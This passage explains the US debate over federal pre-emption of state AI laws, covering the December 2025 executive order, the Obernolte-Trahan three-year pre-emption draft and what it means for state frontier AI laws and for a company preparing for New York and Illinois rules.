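Congress can override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband funding.

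An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since that December, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The courts will have to decide individual cases, but states would find it much harder to resist an override by Congress.

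The most detailed attempt so far is the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

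The override would itself expire after three years, and the state laws would apply again unless its supporters won another vote in Congress. This is a better design than a permanent override, because Congress would have to show that its own rules worked. But Congress might simply keep extending the override, as it did with the research tax credit. The same draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lapsed in 2025, until 2035 (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

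Three years is also a long time to stop states from experimenting. California, New York and Illinois have produced three versions of a frontier AI law, and the differences between them, such as the Illinois audit, will show what each requirement adds. A federal law could let states keep experimenting by setting a minimum that they may exceed. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is their main objection to the present system.

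Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November 2026 midterm elections have made a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Until Congress acts, the AI company behind the job-screening agent has to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Even if Congress then froze those laws, the company would be wise to keep its framework and records current, because the same duties could return three years later.
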